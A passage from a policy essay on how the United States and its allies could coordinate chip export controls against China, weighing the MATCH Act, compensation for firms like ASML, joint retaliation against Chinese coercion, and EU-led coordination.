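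A proposal in Just Security would reward members through trade agreements like the one that calls for Taiwan to align its controls. The MATCH Act would take licensing decisions away from an ally, in place of the Battle Act's threat to end American aid, which was never carried out. Washington could do this without changing its military commitments, and could do it even to an ally that no longer counted on American protection.

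The article also argues that members with matching controls would not need the Foreign Direct Product Rule, so China could no longer invoke its regulations against extraterritorial laws. It calls this "an assertion of sovereignty, not an abdication of it". The Dutch government, however, opposes the MATCH Act because it sees the act as a loss of sovereignty, and a country that adopts a control under threat has not chosen it freely. Matching controls would not end the risk of retaliation either, since China did not need a dispute over extraterritorial law to stop exports from Nexperia's plant.

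An ally that does not trust American protection could still gain from such a group, because it would know that its competitors were giving up the same sales. Some West German officials valued CoCom for this reason. This assurance would matter more to makers of etching and deposition tools, which face several rivals, than to ASML. South Korea and Taiwan might also regain control of licensing decisions that BIS now makes for them. But if the United States kept the right to make exceptions for itself, the other members would face more risk of Chinese retaliation and still lack that assurance.

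### Paying for uneven losses

The costs of an export control are rarely shared evenly. No American company makes immersion lithography machines, so a ban on selling them to China would cost ASML billions but would not directly cost its American competitors in other kinds of equipment anything. In *Washington needs allies to make AI export controls work*, the political scientist Park (2026) argues that the United States must acknowledge and offset these unequal costs if it wants allied cooperation to last. He adds that disagreements within the Trump administration over Nvidia's sales have made the American commitment to controls less credible.

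The United States could compensate allies with cash, tariff relief, purchases or access to technology. In the earlier invented example, an ally that expected little extra protection refused because its benefits came to 8 and its costs to 9. Raising the American payment (M) from 1 to just over 2 would change its decision without any additional troops.

Meaningful compensation would have to be large. The entire Pax Silica Fund, if Congress funded it, would equal about 3 percent of the $9 billion in ASML sales that the MATCH Act might put at risk. ASML's lost profit would be smaller than its lost sales, but officials would have to estimate what it would have sold without the ban, and the company would have an incentive to give a high figure. American taxpayers may also object to paying a profitable foreign company not to sell to China.

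Access to technology costs the Treasury less but is easy to withdraw. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, which Park describes, gave trusted allies broader access to American AI technology than it gave other countries. Within four months of issuing the rule, BIS announced that it would not enforce it.

This design passes the test most easily, since money is useful to an ally whether or not American troops arrive. But a government that doubts a promise to defend it will also doubt a promise to pay it in five years, so it should insist on payment before each year's controls take effect.

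### Answering Chinese retaliation together

Tan proposes that allies respond jointly when China retaliates against any one of them. Under this arrangement, China's October 2025 ban on Nexperia's chips would have triggered joint controls on goods China cannot easily replace, such as machine tools, chemical precursors and parts for making aircraft. The United States and the EU each buy 15 to 16 percent of China's exports, which gives them considerable leverage if they act together.

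The aim of a joint threat is to lower the chance that China retaliates at all. In the same invented example, retaliation would cause damage of 16 and the ally thinks it is 25 percent likely, so the expected damage is 4. If the threat cut that probability to 18 percent, the expected damage would fall to about 2.9, and the ally would match by 8 to 7.9.

Each member would have to accept losses from other members' disputes. A Japanese toolmaker might lose Chinese customers because of a dispute over a Dutch car-chip company, the economic version of what Snyder calls entrapment. Tan acknowledges that the threat works only if every member commits fully and none defects. The most likely defector may be the United States, which settled with Beijing during the Nexperia affair and did little for Japan when China cut off its rare earths. An ally that doubts Washington would defend it has similar grounds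 to doubt that Washington would start a trade war on its behalf.

Tan's other two ideas depend less on courage in a crisis. Allies could invest together in assembly and packaging plants outside China, so that a ban like the one on Nexperia would do less harm. They would also act at the same time, so that no country would lose its Chinese market while others held back. Taxpayers may resist subsidising plants abroad, but a finished plant in Malaysia would keep working even if the US government lost interest.

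He also wants Washington to warn allies before it changes its controls and to plan with them for China's response. The Dutch had advance notice of the affiliates rule, but Tan says American officials presented it "more as a ransom note" than as coordination. He would build on existing bodies, including a G7 platform on economic coercion set up in 2023, and extend Pax Silica to older chips. An ally with doubts would gain from the plants and the warnings, but it should rely little on the promise of joint retaliation until the members have retaliated together at least once.

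### Coordinating without Washington

Allies could also agree on controls among themselves. The EU is a natural place to start because it already has a common law on dual-use goods. But that law mostly follows the international export control regimes, and the EU has no legal basis for uniform controls outside them, according to a Dutch government assessment of a 2024 European Commission white paper. Some members have therefore adopted national controls.

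Common EU controls would make it harder for China to single out the Netherlands, and Washington would have to negotiate with the whole bloc. Elcano argues that 27 separate industrial policies weaken Europe's bargaining position with the United States, which has said it would rather deal with European countries individually. In the Dutch parliament, the GroenLinks-PvdA party pressed for more European power over export controls, while accepting that this was sensitive because the controls are linked to national security. The Dutch government agreed that the EU needed more geopolitical influence.

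In answers to parliament in 2026, the Dutch government said it sought agreement with as many countries as possible, but that each country ultimately decides which controls its national security requires. It uses that principle against the MATCH Act. This creates a difficulty for the Dutch, because the same principle would stop Brussels from overruling a Dutch licence.

Coordination could extend beyond Europe. The Dutch government was asked whether it was discussing the MATCH Act with Japan, Taiwan, South Korea and the Commission. It replied that it was in constant contact with other countries that have the technology, and declined to give details. These supplier countries could negotiate together with Washington over deadlines and licensing standards. They have some leverage because American chipmakers need Dutch and Japanese machines, but using it would hurt their own companies.

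Such a group could not replace the United States. American companies make many of the tools that Chinese factories need, and American law would still apply to machines with American parts. The group's members might also settle on looser controls than Washington wants, particularly if they formed it mainly to resist the MATCH Act.

The benefits to the Netherlands would not depend on American protection, which makes this design attractive to a government that doubts that protection. Taiwan and South Korea would risk more by joining. European governments could support them in a trade dispute but could not replace American forces in Asia, and Washington might do less for them if they joined a group that excludes the United States.
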